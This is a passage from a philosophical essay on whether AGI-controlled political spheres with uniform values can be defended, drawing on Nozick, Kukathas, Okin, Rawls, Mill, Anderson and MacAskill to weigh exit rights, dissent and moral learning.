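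*Cheap founding* would be harder still. Alexander admits that we lack the Archipelago's great advantage, a frontier of unsettled land. A new sphere would also need chips, data centres and some way of defending itself. A group without these could retrain an open model, but if all inhabited territory belonged to a sphere, the group would need permission from the ruler of the place where it lived.

Alexander hopes that people can instead form communities online, as some subcultures already do. That works as long as the surrounding society leaves them alone. Nozick warns that a society can permit an experiment and still make it fail. In his example, the law lets members of a group hold a certain job but forbids anyone to teach them the skills for it. A sphere could likewise allow a religious commune while the sphere's AI tutors taught the commune's children that their parents' faith was a disorder.

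*Effective exit* is weak even where the law makes moving easy. Alexander observes that Americans can move to another state by renting a room there, and that many would prefer Canadian policies, but few move for political reasons because they have jobs, friends, family and property where they live. He thinks those who do leave their country are mostly the very rich and refugees with nothing to lose.

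Those who stay are not necessarily content. Bader points out that people may stay in a community they think inferior because the burden of moving would outweigh the benefit. If moving would be as bad for a family as losing $40,000, their rulers could make life almost $40,000 worse than in the next sphere before the family would gain by leaving. Bader suggests that a state larger than Nozick's might be needed to make moving easier. UniGov already does more than Nozick's state, since it pays for transport and runs classes.

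AI could make some of this easier, for example by translating for migrants and helping them find work. But the same systems could keep residents ignorant of the alternatives, a risk that Nozick listed among the main differences between his model and the real world.

Mike Gibson's *Robert Nozick’s Framework For Utopia* (Thousand Nations, 2009) argues that how hard a society is to leave matters more, morally, than how bad it is, because nobody has to suffer a bad society that she can leave. This is persuasive when there are a thousand other societies, but if there are only three, a believer who is free to leave might find that all of them have banned her religion.

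*Open entry* in Nozick's model depends on competition, since an association admits someone only if its members don't lose by it. But an immigrant's labour would add little or nothing to a sphere whose AGI could already do her work, so no AI sphere would have an economic reason to compete for her. The problem is worse for Patchwork, because an owner who doesn't need workers has much less reason to fear their departure.

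A rich sphere might still let people in because it could easily afford to. Nozick notes that belonging to a community can benefit a newcomer greatly while barely burdening the other members. Rival powers might also welcome defectors for propaganda, as Western governments did in the Cold War. But a person admitted for either reason would depend on another power's goodwill or its quarrel with her own, and could lose her refuge when relations improved. The Archipelago avoids this because its capital must admit her.

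### One power above the communities

The right to leave also has to be enforced. Nozick expects a central authority to do this, as well as prevent invasions and settle disputes, though he leaves its form open. He sorts utopians by how they treat people who disagree. Existential utopians are content if their ideal exists somewhere for those who want it. Missionaries hope to persuade everyone, while imperialists are prepared to use force. Bader stresses that the framework forbids imperialist behaviour, not communities with imperialist beliefs. A power that respected its neighbours could look like an existential utopian from abroad, but it would still be an imperialist if it kept its own citizens from leaving, and the rule against invasion would not help them.

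UniGov can help them because it is stronger than any island. The United States and China have no such authority above them, and under defence dominance neither could force the other to open its borders. A treaty might still guarantee exit, but each power would have to keep its promise voluntarily or because the other could punish it without conquering it.

Communities might be able to restrain aggressors jointly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Nozick allows for a framework without a central authority, and that peaceful communities might find ways to cooperate against imperialists. This is plausible if 999 communities have to restrain one. With three spheres, two would have to restrain the third, which could mean a war between great powers. With two, the only possible enforcer is the offender's rival, which would not be seen as neutral.

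In these respects the framework is closer to one diverse world than to several uniform spheres. A single order has force that nobody can resist and uses it to let people live differently. A defender of several powers can fairly call this dangerous. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas makes a similar complaint about the minimal state in *E pluribus plurum* (2012), which maintains that such a state would not deliver Nozick's utopia. According to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, Kukathas argues that the state would have to raise taxes, which might ruin communities that produce little surplus, and that it would decide how easy leaving should be. He also argues that it would have its own interests and the force to reshape society around them. Kukathas thinks anarchy would serve the framework better.

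Mark Friedman, who wrote the Natural Rights Libertarian post, replies that Nozick is describing an ideal state, so the bad behaviour of actual states doesn't refute him. He adds that existing anarchies are violent. Bader points out that Nozick shows at most that nothing larger than a minimal state is compatible with every utopia, which leaves open whether a smaller state, or none, would be enough.

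Friedman's reply may succeed as a defence of Nozick, but it offers little reassurance to anyone deciding who should control AGI, since the candidates are actual states and companies. A UniGov with loyal AI soldiers might never have to give up power, and if it stopped valuing variety, the whole world could become uniform. A second power might prevent that, which is a real argument for having more than one sphere, but it doesn't require any sphere to be uniform. Each power could run its own framework, with many communities and free movement between them. Nozick mentions a small version of this, in which different parts of a country try slightly different frameworks and learn from one another. Residents would still depend on their own power to respect the framework, but they could find a different way of life without crossing a hostile border.

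### When exit fails

In the example with ten questions, a person who could choose among three spheres found one that matched her views on about 6.6. Now suppose she has to stay where she grew up, and each power chose its answers without regard to its residents. On average her sphere matches her views on five questions, the same as a single uniform world would, so the other spheres don't improve the fit between her and her society. If each power followed its own majority, and majorities differed between spheres, she would do somewhat better. But the surveys found that people's countries explain only a modest part of their views, so the improvement would probably be small.

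Part of Nozick's argument doesn't depend on people being able to move. He compares diverse communities to genetic variety in a species, which helps when conditions change. Sealed spheres could still have this benefit, because an institution that failed in one might survive in another. Rulers and reformers could also learn moral lessons from what they saw abroad. But neither benefit gives a person who has to stay a society closer to the one she wants.

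Exit helps even when only some people can leave. Alexander mentions Jews who left Eastern Europe for America and Black Americans who left the South, and argues that employers who lose enough workers may start treating the rest better. Having another society to go to made an enormous difference to those who left. Rulers would feel less pressure if machines could replace the workers, but an open border would still rescue some of the people who most needed to leave.

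The people left behind are harder to fit into the argument, as Nozick acknowledged. He remarked that friends of liberty had never thought America's existence made the tsars' practices legitimate. He raised this as a difficulty for his own framework, where a community might change after a member had spent most of her life in it. His answer was that she could sign a contract on joining that promised her compensation if the community changed. Someone born into an AI sphere would have had no chance to negotiate such a contract.

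## Philosophical argument: what is owed to people who cannot leave

A woman born into an AI sphere that bans her religion gains nothing from another sphere that permits it if she can't get there, however many believers live freely in it. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism adds up gains and losses across a society as if they all belonged to one person. Someone who has a painful operation gets something back for the pain if her own health improves, but not if only a stranger's does. Philosophers call this objection the separateness of persons, and Nozick also relied on it.

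Utilitarians answer that every government burdens some people to help others, and couldn't build a road otherwise. But the objection allows some burdens. A family that loses its garden to a road can receive a payment, use the road and vote against the next one. The believer gets nothing comparable, because her rulers could only tell her that people like her are free somewhere else.

### Whose options a second sphere enlarges

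Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that a person needs suitable mental abilities, independence from coercion and manipulation, and an adequate range of options to be autonomous, or partly the author of her own life. He imagined a man trapped in a pit with enough food to survive, who can make only trivial choices, such as whether to eat now or later. He also imagined a woman who shares a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her, so that all her choices are about staying alive. In his view, an adequate range has to include both trivial and important choices, and the options must differ from one another, so a city flat and a house in the suburbs offer more choice than a hundred identical houses.

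Raz's condition concerns what each person can choose, so a difference between spheres counts only for people who can cross the border. Suppose k uniform spheres each offer one way of life, and a share m of humanity can move freely among them. The average number of ways of life open to a person is then

1 + (k − 1)m.

If there are three spheres, each with one way of life, and 5 per cent of people can move between them, those people have three options and everyone else has one. The average is 1.1 options per person, which overstates what most people have. If each sphere allowed all three ways of life, everyone would have three options even if nobody could move.

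A defender of spheres can point out that Raz didn't think anyone has a right to a particular option. A sphere with one official religion might still let people choose their work, friends and spouses, and that could be an adequate range of options. Whether a sphere passes Raz's test therefore depends largely on how much of life is uniform. A sphere with a single legal code might pass, but one whose AI systems steered everyone towards the same kind of family, faith and career probably wouldn't.

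### Freedom to leave as the main protection

Kukathas asks much less of a society than Raz does. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he imagines many communities that tolerate one another, each sovereign over its own way of life. As Fagan explains in *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'* (2006), Kukathas holds that a member's only fundamental right is the right to leave, and that any other right either derives from it or is granted by the community. His reason is that people disagree about the value of freedom and equality. If a state imposed liberal rights on a community that rejected them, it would force the members to live against their conscience, which he considers the most important human motivation.

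According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on multiculturalism, he would tolerate communities that leave children illiterate, enforce arranged marriages and deny their members conventional medicine. He admits that this puts many children at the mercy of their groups, but he is reluctant to let states decide what is right for people with different moral standards.

Kukathas also denies that a life has to be examined to be worth living. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, describes Kukathas's example of a Muslim fisherman in Kelantan, Malaysia, who knows little of the world beyond his area but has family, friends, pride in his skill and a religion that gives his life meaning. Such a man may have an interest in not having his beliefs challenged. In another example, Fatima has accepted her role as a wife and mother and doesn't want to live anywhere but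 her village. Kukathas considers her free because nobody would stop her from leaving, even if she doesn't know she could.

This theory is probably the most helpful one for a defender of uniform spheres, because it permits almost any degree of uniformity. But a sphere that closed its borders would violate the one right the theory requires.

### Why the people who most need exit can least use it

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that women often have the most reason to leave a group and the least ability to do so. In many groups girls get less schooling than boys. They marry young, sometimes to men they didn't choose, and find it harder to divorce than their husbands do. They also learn from childhood to put other people's needs first. Each gives women a reason to leave and makes leaving harder. The right to leave is therefore weakest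 in the communities that treat women worst, which is a serious fault in a right meant to protect them.

*Living According to Conscience* (Baccarini and Perhat, 2021) makes a related point by changing Fatima's story. In this version, Meliha lives in a closed community where her husband makes every important decision. She thinks this is wrong, but she doesn't know that other communities exist. Nobody forces her to stay, yet she lives against her conscience, which is what Kukathas wanted to prevent. Even if she learned of the other communities, she would still face a journey that might kill her and a society where she had no idea how to support herself.

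Kukathas can reply that every choice means giving something up, and that an employer who raises a worker's wages does nothing wrong by making it harder for her to quit. Baccarini and Perhat answer that Meliha's community has deliberately made all her prospects outside it miserable. A higher wage makes staying more attractive without making any other job worse.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* lists four conditions that the political theorist William Galston set for a meaningful right to leave. A person must know that alternatives exist, be able to assess them, be free from brainwashing and be fit to take part in another way of life. Someone leaving a country also needs another state to accept them. Suppose each of the five conditions holds for 80 per cent of people. If the conditions are independent, only about a third of people can leave (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).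 If the same 20 per cent fail all five, 80 per cent can leave, but removing any one obstacle helps none of the rest. Okin's argument suggests that the obstacles tend to fall on the same people. In an AI sphere, one set of tutoring systems could weaken Galston's four conditions for everyone at once.

Brian Barry argued in *Culture and Equality* (2001) that the state should prevent or compensate for losses that a group has no right to impose on a member who leaves, such as that of her livelihood. The state can't restore the comfort that a former believer took in her faith, and it shouldn't make her old friends see her, because they are free to choose their company. Courts don't always take Barry's view. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada refused two expelled members a share of their Hutterite colony's property. Barry's approach also needs a state with authority over the group, and spheres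 would have no such state.

Fagan adds that a person who leaves may lose her sense of who she is, an obstacle the law can do little to remove. He cites Sawitri Saharso's research on abused wives in Hindustani communities in the Netherlands. They had the same legal right to divorce as anyone else there, but they had generally grown up believing that a woman's standing depends on her marriage, and their families feared the disgrace of taking them back. Barry might not have said that these women lacked the opportunity to leave, because he held that culture affects whether people are willing to take an opportunity, not whether they have one. David Miller replied that people don't really have an opportunity if they would lose too much by taking it. Miller seems right about the abused wives, but his view needs some limit, or it would imply that anyone deeply attached to her home lacks the opportunity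 to leave it.

Okin also questioned why the person who suffers the injustice should be the one to leave. A devout Catholic woman who wants a say in how her Church is run doesn't want a different church. A more tolerant sphere abroad would be no remedy for someone like her, even if she could move there for free.

### The case for tolerating other peoples

Rawls was more tolerant of whole societies than his objection to utilitarianism might suggest. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he argued that liberal countries should accept some non-liberal ones as equals. He called a people "decent" if it has no aggressive aims, secures basic human rights and consults its members through groups that represent them. His imaginary example, Kazanistan, reserves its highest offices for Muslims but lets people practise other religions without fear, and its officials have to answer dissenters. Rawls thought liberal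 countries shouldn't press such a society to become liberal, because peoples deserve respect and a decent society that receives it is more likely to reform itself.

Michael Walzer reached a similar conclusion in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He argued that members of a political community have a right to shape its institutions through their own struggles, even if the results are bad. Foreigners usually know too little to judge whether a government fits its community, so they should presume that it does unless it massacres, enslaves or expels people on a large scale.

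Critics of Rawls, including Kok-Chor Tan, argue that he gives peoples the consideration that liberals owe to persons. A liberal state can tolerate an illiberal church partly because a member who leaves it is still a citizen with full rights. A dissenter in Kazanistan has no such citizenship to fall back on. David Luban objected to Walzer that a government may fit its people only as a boot fits the face it has been pressing on, because it has forced them into that shape.

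A uniform AI sphere might not qualify for this tolerance anyway. Walzer's argument assumes that people can overthrow a government if enough of them want to, and loyal AI police could make that impossible. Rawls expected a decent people to allow and assist emigration. He conceded that a right to emigrate may seem pointless if no country has to admit the emigrant, but compared it to the right to marry, which also depends on someone else's agreement. The comparison understates the problem, because someone who finds no spouse can live unmarried, while someone whom no other sphere admits remains under the power she wanted to escape.

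Rawls and Walzer also mainly discuss what outsiders may do. Even if sanctions or war against a sphere would be wrong, its dissenters could still have a just complaint against their own rulers.

### What leaving does for those who stay

Some people's ability to leave may also help those who can't. Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the threat of exit can make voice, or complaint, more effective, because rulers who fear losing people have a reason to listen to them, as European princes did when they competed for mobile scholars. But easy exit can also weaken voice, because the people who would have complained most effectively may leave first. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's state railway stayed bad partly because dissatisfied customers could switch to trucks. IEA (2021), reviewing Ilya Somin's case for a right to move, raises a similar worry about people left behind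 under oppressive regimes.

East Germany provides unusually good evidence on both effects. About 2.7 million people left for West Germany between 1949 and August 1961, when the East German government built the Berlin Wall. Roughly 199,000 left in 1960 and 21,000 in 1962. Many who left in later years were pensioners with official permission or prisoners whose release West Germany had paid for. About 340,000 people left in 1989, the year the border opened, which suggests that many had still wanted to leave.

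Hirschman returned to the case in a 1993 essay and concluded that exit had weakened voice for most of East Germany's history. West Germany offered potential opponents an escape, and the East German government sometimes expelled troublesome writers there, so the opposition was weaker than Poland's. In 1989, however, seeing so many people leave helped bring others onto the streets. Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim (2003) compared East German districts and found that emigration encouraged protest up to a point but reduced it beyond that, probably because it broke up the networks that protesters relied on.

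East Germans were also unusually well placed to emigrate. West Germans spoke their language, and West Germany treated them as its own citizens. Even so, one government's decision cut departures by about nine-tenths. Residents of an AI sphere would probably have a less welcoming neighbour, and their rulers would have better surveillance than East Germany's had.

Surveys suggest that few people who would like to emigrate are close to doing so. In Gallup's worldwide polls in the mid-2010s, about 14 per cent of adults said they would like to move permanently to another country if they could, and by 2021 the share had risen to about 16 per cent. The International Organization for Migration analysed Gallup's surveys from 2010 to 2015 and found that only 1.3 per cent planned to move within a year and 0.4 per cent had begun to prepare. The gap between wishes and plans doesn't measure how many people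 are trapped, because it is easy to say you want to move, and many people who want to are looking for better pay, not different laws. But the surveys also leave out anyone like Meliha, who would want to leave if she knew she could.

People who leave a country aren't always beyond its government's reach. Freedom House's *Collaboration and Resistance* (2026) recorded 126 new cases of direct, physical repression of people abroad in 2025, bringing its total since 2014 to 1,375. At least 54 governments have tried to silence dissidents abroad since 2014, and the cases occurred in 107 host countries, according to Freedom House's press release. The Jakarta Post's *Transnational repression worsened last year* (2026) reports that China was the leading perpetrator in 2025, followed by Vietnam and Russia.

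Freedom House counted 126 cases from public reports and thinks these are probably only a small fraction of the total. Even if the true number were many times higher, it would be small compared with the number of emigrants, though one abduction can frighten a whole community of exiles. Sixty-nine of the cases occurred in Southeast Asia and East Africa, where authoritarian governments had been helping one another. These cases support the earlier worry that an exile could lose her refuge once rival powers found a reason to cooperate.

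### A population designed to approve

The argument so far has concerned people who want to leave, or would if they knew more. In the scenario from the Forethought essay, rulers design a population to support them sincerely, so nobody would want to leave even if they knew more. The philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote the essay, adds that people might make their own convictions permanent, for example to prove their loyalty to a party or because their neighbours expected it.

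If nobody objects, it isn't obvious that the regime has wronged anyone. Kukathas held that a person's freedom depends on whether she may act on her preferences, not on what those preferences are. On that view, people designed to approve of the regime are free as long as the border is open. This makes some sense, since all parents shape what their children want, and outsiders can be too quick to dismiss other people's choices. Bhikhu Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, gives the example of Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who freely wore headscarves, partly to reassure their parents and partly to show the boys at school how they wished to be treated, while many French feminists saw only subordination.

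Clare Chambers, in *Sex, Culture, and Justice*, argues on the other side that if a culture shapes people's choices, it is problematic to judge the culture's justice by those choices. The same point applies to approval as evidence. Approval counts in a regime's favour only if

P(approval | just regime) > P(approval | unjust regime).

If the rulers can guarantee approval whatever they do, both probabilities are 1, and approval isn't evidence that the regime is just or unjust. A critic therefore needs some other ground for saying that it wrongs people.

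One possible ground is that the rulers have taken away the alternatives. Onora O'Neill, whom Fagan quotes, argues that consent doesn't make an arrangement legitimate if people lacked the capacity or opportunity to do anything else. Cudd argues compatibly in *Oppression by Choice* (1994) that oppressed people can choose rationally and still be coerced. Raz's requirement of independence from manipulation supports the same conclusion, though a critic who doesn't value autonomy will ask why such independence should matter to someone who is content.

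The answer may depend on how the rulers produced the contentment. If they altered the minds of adults who had objected, they wronged those adults, and later gratitude doesn't change that. If they designed a child's convictions, they arguably took away what Joel Feinberg called her right to an open future. The hardest case is a new being, human or artificial, whom the rulers created with the preferences they wanted. With very different preferences, she might have been someone else, so she may be unable to say that her designers made her worse off. This is a version of what Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. Many people will still think that breeding a contented slave wrongs the slave. A utilitarian who cares only about happiness will disagree, unless a different being in the slave's place would have been happier.

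People who are content don't suffer as Meliha does, so the absence of complaint removes something bad. But it removes the wrong done to them only if we take their preferences as given, however those came about. It also weakens the case for having several spheres, because a difference between spheres can't widen the choices of people designed never to want it.

### Whether future numbers outweigh present victims

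Longtermists, who think that improving the far future is a key moral priority, might accept that uniform spheres wrong many people now but consider the future more important. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), use 10²⁴ as their main estimate of the expected number of future lives. If making spheres uniform reduced the chance of ruining all those lives by one in a million, the expected gain would be 10¹⁸ lives. That is more than 100 million for every person alive today, so on this view the wrong done to the believer who can't leave her sphere would count for very little.

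The calculation depends on there being a reason to think that uniformity within the spheres, and not just the existence of several spheres, would make the future safer. It also counts future beneficiaries but leaves out future victims. If the arrangement lasted and wronged 1 per cent of each generation, the 10²⁴ lives would include 10²² victims. The size of the future is therefore a reason to discount the injustice only if the injustice ends early, which it might not in a locked-in sphere.

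Other critics reject adding up benefits across people. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines that equipment has fallen on Jones, a technician at a television station, and is giving him painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer has nearly as strong a complaint as Jones. Emma Curran has applied this kind of reasoning to longtermism. In the example above, each future person gains at most a one-in-a-million chance of a better life, while the believer's loss is certain.

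Longtermists can reply that an entire ruined future is much worse than an interrupted football match, and that a harm doesn't become trivial because nobody can say in advance who will suffer it. This is a strong reply to anyone who would ignore future people. But even some utilitarians are wary of the conclusions that counting so many future people can support. Peter Singer warned in 2021 that viewing present problems in terms of humanity's survival can shrink them to almost nothing and justify almost anything.

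When Greaves and MacAskill extend their argument to people who aren't utilitarians, they limit it to choices that violate no serious moral constraint. Forcing a believer to stay, or designing her children to despise her faith, would seem to violate one.

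## Philosophical argument: whether moral reflection needs dissent inside each society

A sphere that wrongs its residents might still help humanity learn, because people elsewhere can compare its laws with their own. This is probably the best philosophical argument for tolerating uniform spheres. It depends on societies being able to learn enough from one another's example even if nobody inside them is free to argue.

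### Variety as an end in itself

Some philosophers think variety is good whether or not anyone learns from it. MacAskill defends a version of this view in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026). He compares two worlds with the same number of people. In the first, everyone has a very good life and hardly any two lives are alike. In the second, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in the first. He thinks the first world is better, but most theories of population ethics imply the opposite. Raising every life in the first world to the level of the best one would improve that world, because some people would gain and nobody would lose. The improved world would have the same number of people at the same level of welfare as the world of copies, so if only welfare matters, the two are equally good. The world of copies would then be better than the original varied world.

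On MacAskill's alternative, each near-duplicate of an existing life or experience adds less value than the one before. Suppose a world contains 12 units of welfare, and x units in one kind of life contribute x/(1 + x) to the world's value. If everyone has the same kind of life, the world's value is 12/13, or about 0.9. Three kinds of life with 4 units each give 2.4, and twelve kinds with one unit each give 6. Three uniform spheres, each with a different kind of life, would therefore recover about 29 per cent of the value lost by having one kind of life instead of twelve.

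This example exaggerates the effect. MacAskill suggests that duplicates lose little value until there are enormous numbers of them, so on his view uniformity among the eight billion people alive now would hardly matter. He also measures diversity by kinds of experience rather than by value systems. A monk, a deep-sea diver and a surgeon might have very different experiences and still agree about every moral and political question. A power could therefore silence all dissent and still do well by this measure if its residents led varied lives.

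Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that variety creates value through discovery, as people work out in their own lives what is worth caring about. The philosophers Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen make a similar argument in a draft paper, according to *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), a post on Eric Schwitzgebel's blog. They think society benefits if some people develop unusual moral visions, because a few of these may be real advances even though most will be mistaken. MacAskill agrees that variety is often useful and denies only that its usefulness fully explains its appeal. The argument from usefulness is the one that matters for dissent, and it is much older.

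### Mill's experiments in living

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that because people are fallible, they should be free to try different ways of living as well as to hold different opinions. In a 1991 paper, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson treats Mill's own youth as one of these experiments. His father brought him up on Jeremy Bentham's theory of happiness. At twenty Mill fell into a depression that the theory couldn't explain, and Wordsworth's poetry helped him recover. Having lived by the theory and found that it failed him, he concluded that Bentham had left out much of what makes life worth living.

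Mill also applied the idea to civilisations. He asked why Europe had kept improving while China, which he thought talented and in some respects wise, had, he believed, stood still for thousands of years. Historians no longer accept that picture of China, so the contrast only illustrates his point. He argued that Chinese institutions had made people alike, whereas Europe had a "plurality of paths". Its individuals, classes and nations had differed greatly, and although each wanted to force the rest onto its own path, none had succeeded for long.

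Mill's passage on Europe treats both persons and nations as experimenters. It gives some support to relying on diversity between spheres, since Europe's states were often intolerant at home and, in Mill's view, still learned from each other. But he thought Europe was losing its advantage even though its nations were as separate as ever. In England, he wrote, people of different ranks, trades and neighbourhoods had once lived in practically different worlds, but now they read the same things and went to the same places. He wanted more individuals to be eccentric, and he didn't suggest that differences between England and France made up for conformity within England.

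Mill's account of China is worse for the compensation claim. China was already one sphere among several and differed enormously from Europe, yet he wrote that it had stopped improving and that any further improvement would have to come from foreigners. He evidently thought foreign examples could eventually rescue a uniform society, but he regarded needing such a rescue as a failure.

Mill also gave a reason to doubt that foreign dissent can replace domestic dissent. He thought we understand an objection properly only if we hear it from people who believe it and defend it in earnest, not from a teacher's summary. Residents of a uniform sphere might hear about other ways of life only from AI tutors that follow the instructions of the sphere's rulers.

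### Why the people a practice harms must be able to contest it

Anderson's later paper *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006) explains what a society loses when some of its members can't object. She follows John Dewey in treating democracy as a way to try out policies and learn from the results. Her main case comes from Bina Agarwal's research on village groups that managed forests in South Asia. These groups, run mostly by men, restricted the gathering of firewood, which was women's work. The women knew a great deal about the forest, and they were the first to discover which rules were unworkable, because they had to walk further for fuel or break the rules. By leaving them out, the groups lost information they needed to correct their mistakes.

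In a 2014 lecture on Britain's abolition of slavery, Anderson described another problem besides missing information. She argued that power biases moral judgement, because people who benefit from a practice easily mistake their interests for what is right. She thought that argument alone rarely corrects this bias, and that the people with the least power have to press their claims through petitions, protests or disobedience.

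Philip Kitcher reaches a similar conclusion in *Moral Progress* (2021). He thinks of moral progress as solving problems in how people live together, rather than approaching a final truth. In his view, a good moral inquiry would represent everyone a practice affects, use the best available information, and require participants to engage seriously with each other's points of view. He describes two ways in which societies fall short of this. People may complain without anyone listening, or they may have absorbed the role society gives them and not complain at all. The designed populations in the previous section would be an extreme case of the second failure.

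If Anderson and Kitcher are right, uniform spheres learn poorly even from each other. Suppose one sphere lets employers use AI to monitor workers every minute of the day, and another forbids it. Outsiders can compare wages and suicide rates, but the workers could tell them that the monitoring ruined their friendships, or that employers were recording suicides as accidents. If the first sphere's rulers silence these workers, that sphere loses the people most likely to reform it, and the other sphere gets misleading evidence.

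The rulers might not have to wait for complaints to detect harm, since a sufficiently capable AI system could interview every worker in private and report what it found. This could supply much of the missing information, but it wouldn't remove the bias, because the rulers would still decide which findings counted as harm and whether to act on them.

There are also wrongs that their victims cannot contest. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) accepts that much of past moral progress came from the advocacy of groups who suffered discrimination and cruelty. But chickens can't advocate for themselves, and future digital minds might enjoy a servitude that is nevertheless bad. Somebody else has to object in these cases, and a second sphere is useful because a critic there may do this as well as one at home. She still needs people in the first sphere who are free to repeat what she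 says.

### Whether new ideas need shelter

The best reply in defense of separation is that open debate can also destroy good ideas. A new moral view is usually unpopular and badly worked out. A border would give its few supporters time to learn what is right about it. In a single worldwide debate, where AI systems could produce a hundred objections to any proposal within seconds, they might give up before then.

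Alasdair MacIntyre's work lends this some support. He argued in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) that people reason about justice from within traditions, which develop their own standards over generations. A critic who applies the standards of one tradition to another may reject the second without understanding it. If a single global culture judged every tradition it met this way, it could eliminate some that deserved to survive.

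But MacIntyre also described a living tradition, in *After Virtue* (1981), as a long-running argument that is partly about the tradition's own aims. In his account, a tradition advances when its members run into a problem they can't solve, and they sometimes find the answer in a rival tradition, so they need critics within the tradition and some contact with outsiders. A power that wrote one version of Confucian or Christian doctrine into all its AI systems would end that argument, even if it preserved the tradition's conclusions.

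A shelter can also be much smaller than a sphere. Miranda Fricker, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), describes how Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept molesting her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she had no name for what had happened, so she cited personal reasons, and her claim failed. Women at Cornell then met to compare experiences, found that many of them had similar stories, and settled on the term "sexual harassment". They needed some privacy to work this out, but they also needed the freedom to campaign in public afterwards. Nancy Fraser argued more generally, in a 1990 essay, that subordinate groups need places to withdraw to and also use them to prepare for wider debate.

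The border of a uniform sphere protects the tradition already in power, which faces the least danger at home, rather than people like Wood. Such borders would also shelter at most two or three traditions, while a sphere that tolerated private meetings and separate schools could shelter thousands.

I don't want to dismiss the worry about a single global debate, however.

If a few very persuasive AI systems spread one culture everywhere, communities might not be able to protect their traditions by keeping to themselves, and a power that kept those systems out of its sphere could preserve ideas that would otherwise vanish. This is a good reason to want several spheres, but not to want uniformity inside them, because traditions can survive beside people who reject them. The Amish and Orthodox Jews have done so as small minorities for centuries.

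### The long reflection and the exploratory world

Some philosophers have asked how to arrange the whole world for moral learning. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposed that humanity first make itself safe from catastrophe and then enter a "long reflection", in which it works out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems. He suggested that the reflection might take centuries or more. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, quoted in Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, wrote of perhaps tens of thousands of years.

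MacAskill put more weight on practical trials in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He described a "morally exploratory world" in which different societies would try different ways of living, people could move between them, and ideas would spread through argument and example instead of conquest. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), he compares this to Nozick's meta-utopia and Alexander's Archipelago, and says its core idea is that individual free choice would lead the best societies to win out over time. Uniform spheres would provide different societies but not this free choice, so a society might last only because it was rich or well armed. Robin Hanson has related doubts about selection among cultures, which formal models can make more precise.

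MacAskill also acknowledges a paradox in the exploratory world. To keep values open to change, the world would have to lock in some institutions, such as free speech, free movement and a ban on conquest. Otherwise the first society strong enough to shut down the others could do so. But the institutions chosen may be the wrong ones, and they would be hard to change later. A treaty that locked in only the borders between uniform spheres wouldn't keep values open, because each power could still stop all moral change within its own sphere.

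Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, objects to the whole idea of a long reflection. He argues that ordinary choices often add up within decades to changes that would be prohibitively difficult to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take very strong global coordination, in practice something like a world government that controls what people build and do. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that restricting physical progress might damage people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. One commenter on *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* replies that Hanson doesn't share the aim of making the future good by present human values. That may explain his strong opposition, but people who share the aim can still fear what a world government would do with its power.

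Having several powers would reduce this danger, since none of them could halt change everywhere. But if each sphere were uniform, its ruler would still have the kind of control Hanson fears, over a third or half of humanity instead of all of it, and would have made no commitment to reflect.

A less drastic way to reach a long reflection is to start with a short one. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* suggests that the leading country might pause frontier AI development for a month, which decision-makers could use to judge whether they needed another. But a government could also extend its power in steps. If it is secure for ten years, it might use them to make itself secure for another twenty, and then for forty. In a sphere without critics, this seems more likely than longer reflection, because the rulers have an obvious reason to keep power, while the people who might ask for more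 reflection can't speak out.

### Viatopia

MacAskill uses "viatopia" as a general term for a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. The long reflection is one proposal for such a society. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which picks a final destination, and with solving urgent problems one at a time. He compares a viatopian society to a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do but gets a good education to keep her options open. In a footnote, he specifies that a viatopia must have at least half the expected value of a guarantee of one of the best feasible outcomes.

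Uniform spheres could still have some of what he thinks such a society needs, including material abundance, scientific knowledge and a very low risk of catastrophe. But he also wants people to be able and motivated to reflect on their values, and to deliberate collectively in a way that lets better arguments win over time. A uniform sphere would be bad at both. Several spheres might keep more futures possible than a single uniform world, but only while each could still change course.

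The essay doesn't explicitly rule out uniformity. David Mathers, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed that it doesn't mention concentrated power. *Why Viatopia is Important* quotes an earlier description by MacAskill that did include a society "where many different moral points of view can flourish".

Wei Dai, another commenter, doubts that free deliberation would work well anyway. People disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and he thinks the vast majority lack the cognitive capacity and philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values. This is a serious objection to the view that dissent produces progress by itself. But it is a weak argument for uniform spheres, since there is no particular reason to think that rulers reflect better than their subjects.

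### How many moral views should hold power

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (April 2026) estimates that roughly 10,000 to 1,000,000 people should hold power if the aim is a near-best future, provided they differ from each other about as much as randomly chosen people do. In these terms, a perfectly uniform sphere counts as about one powerholder, however many officials it has.

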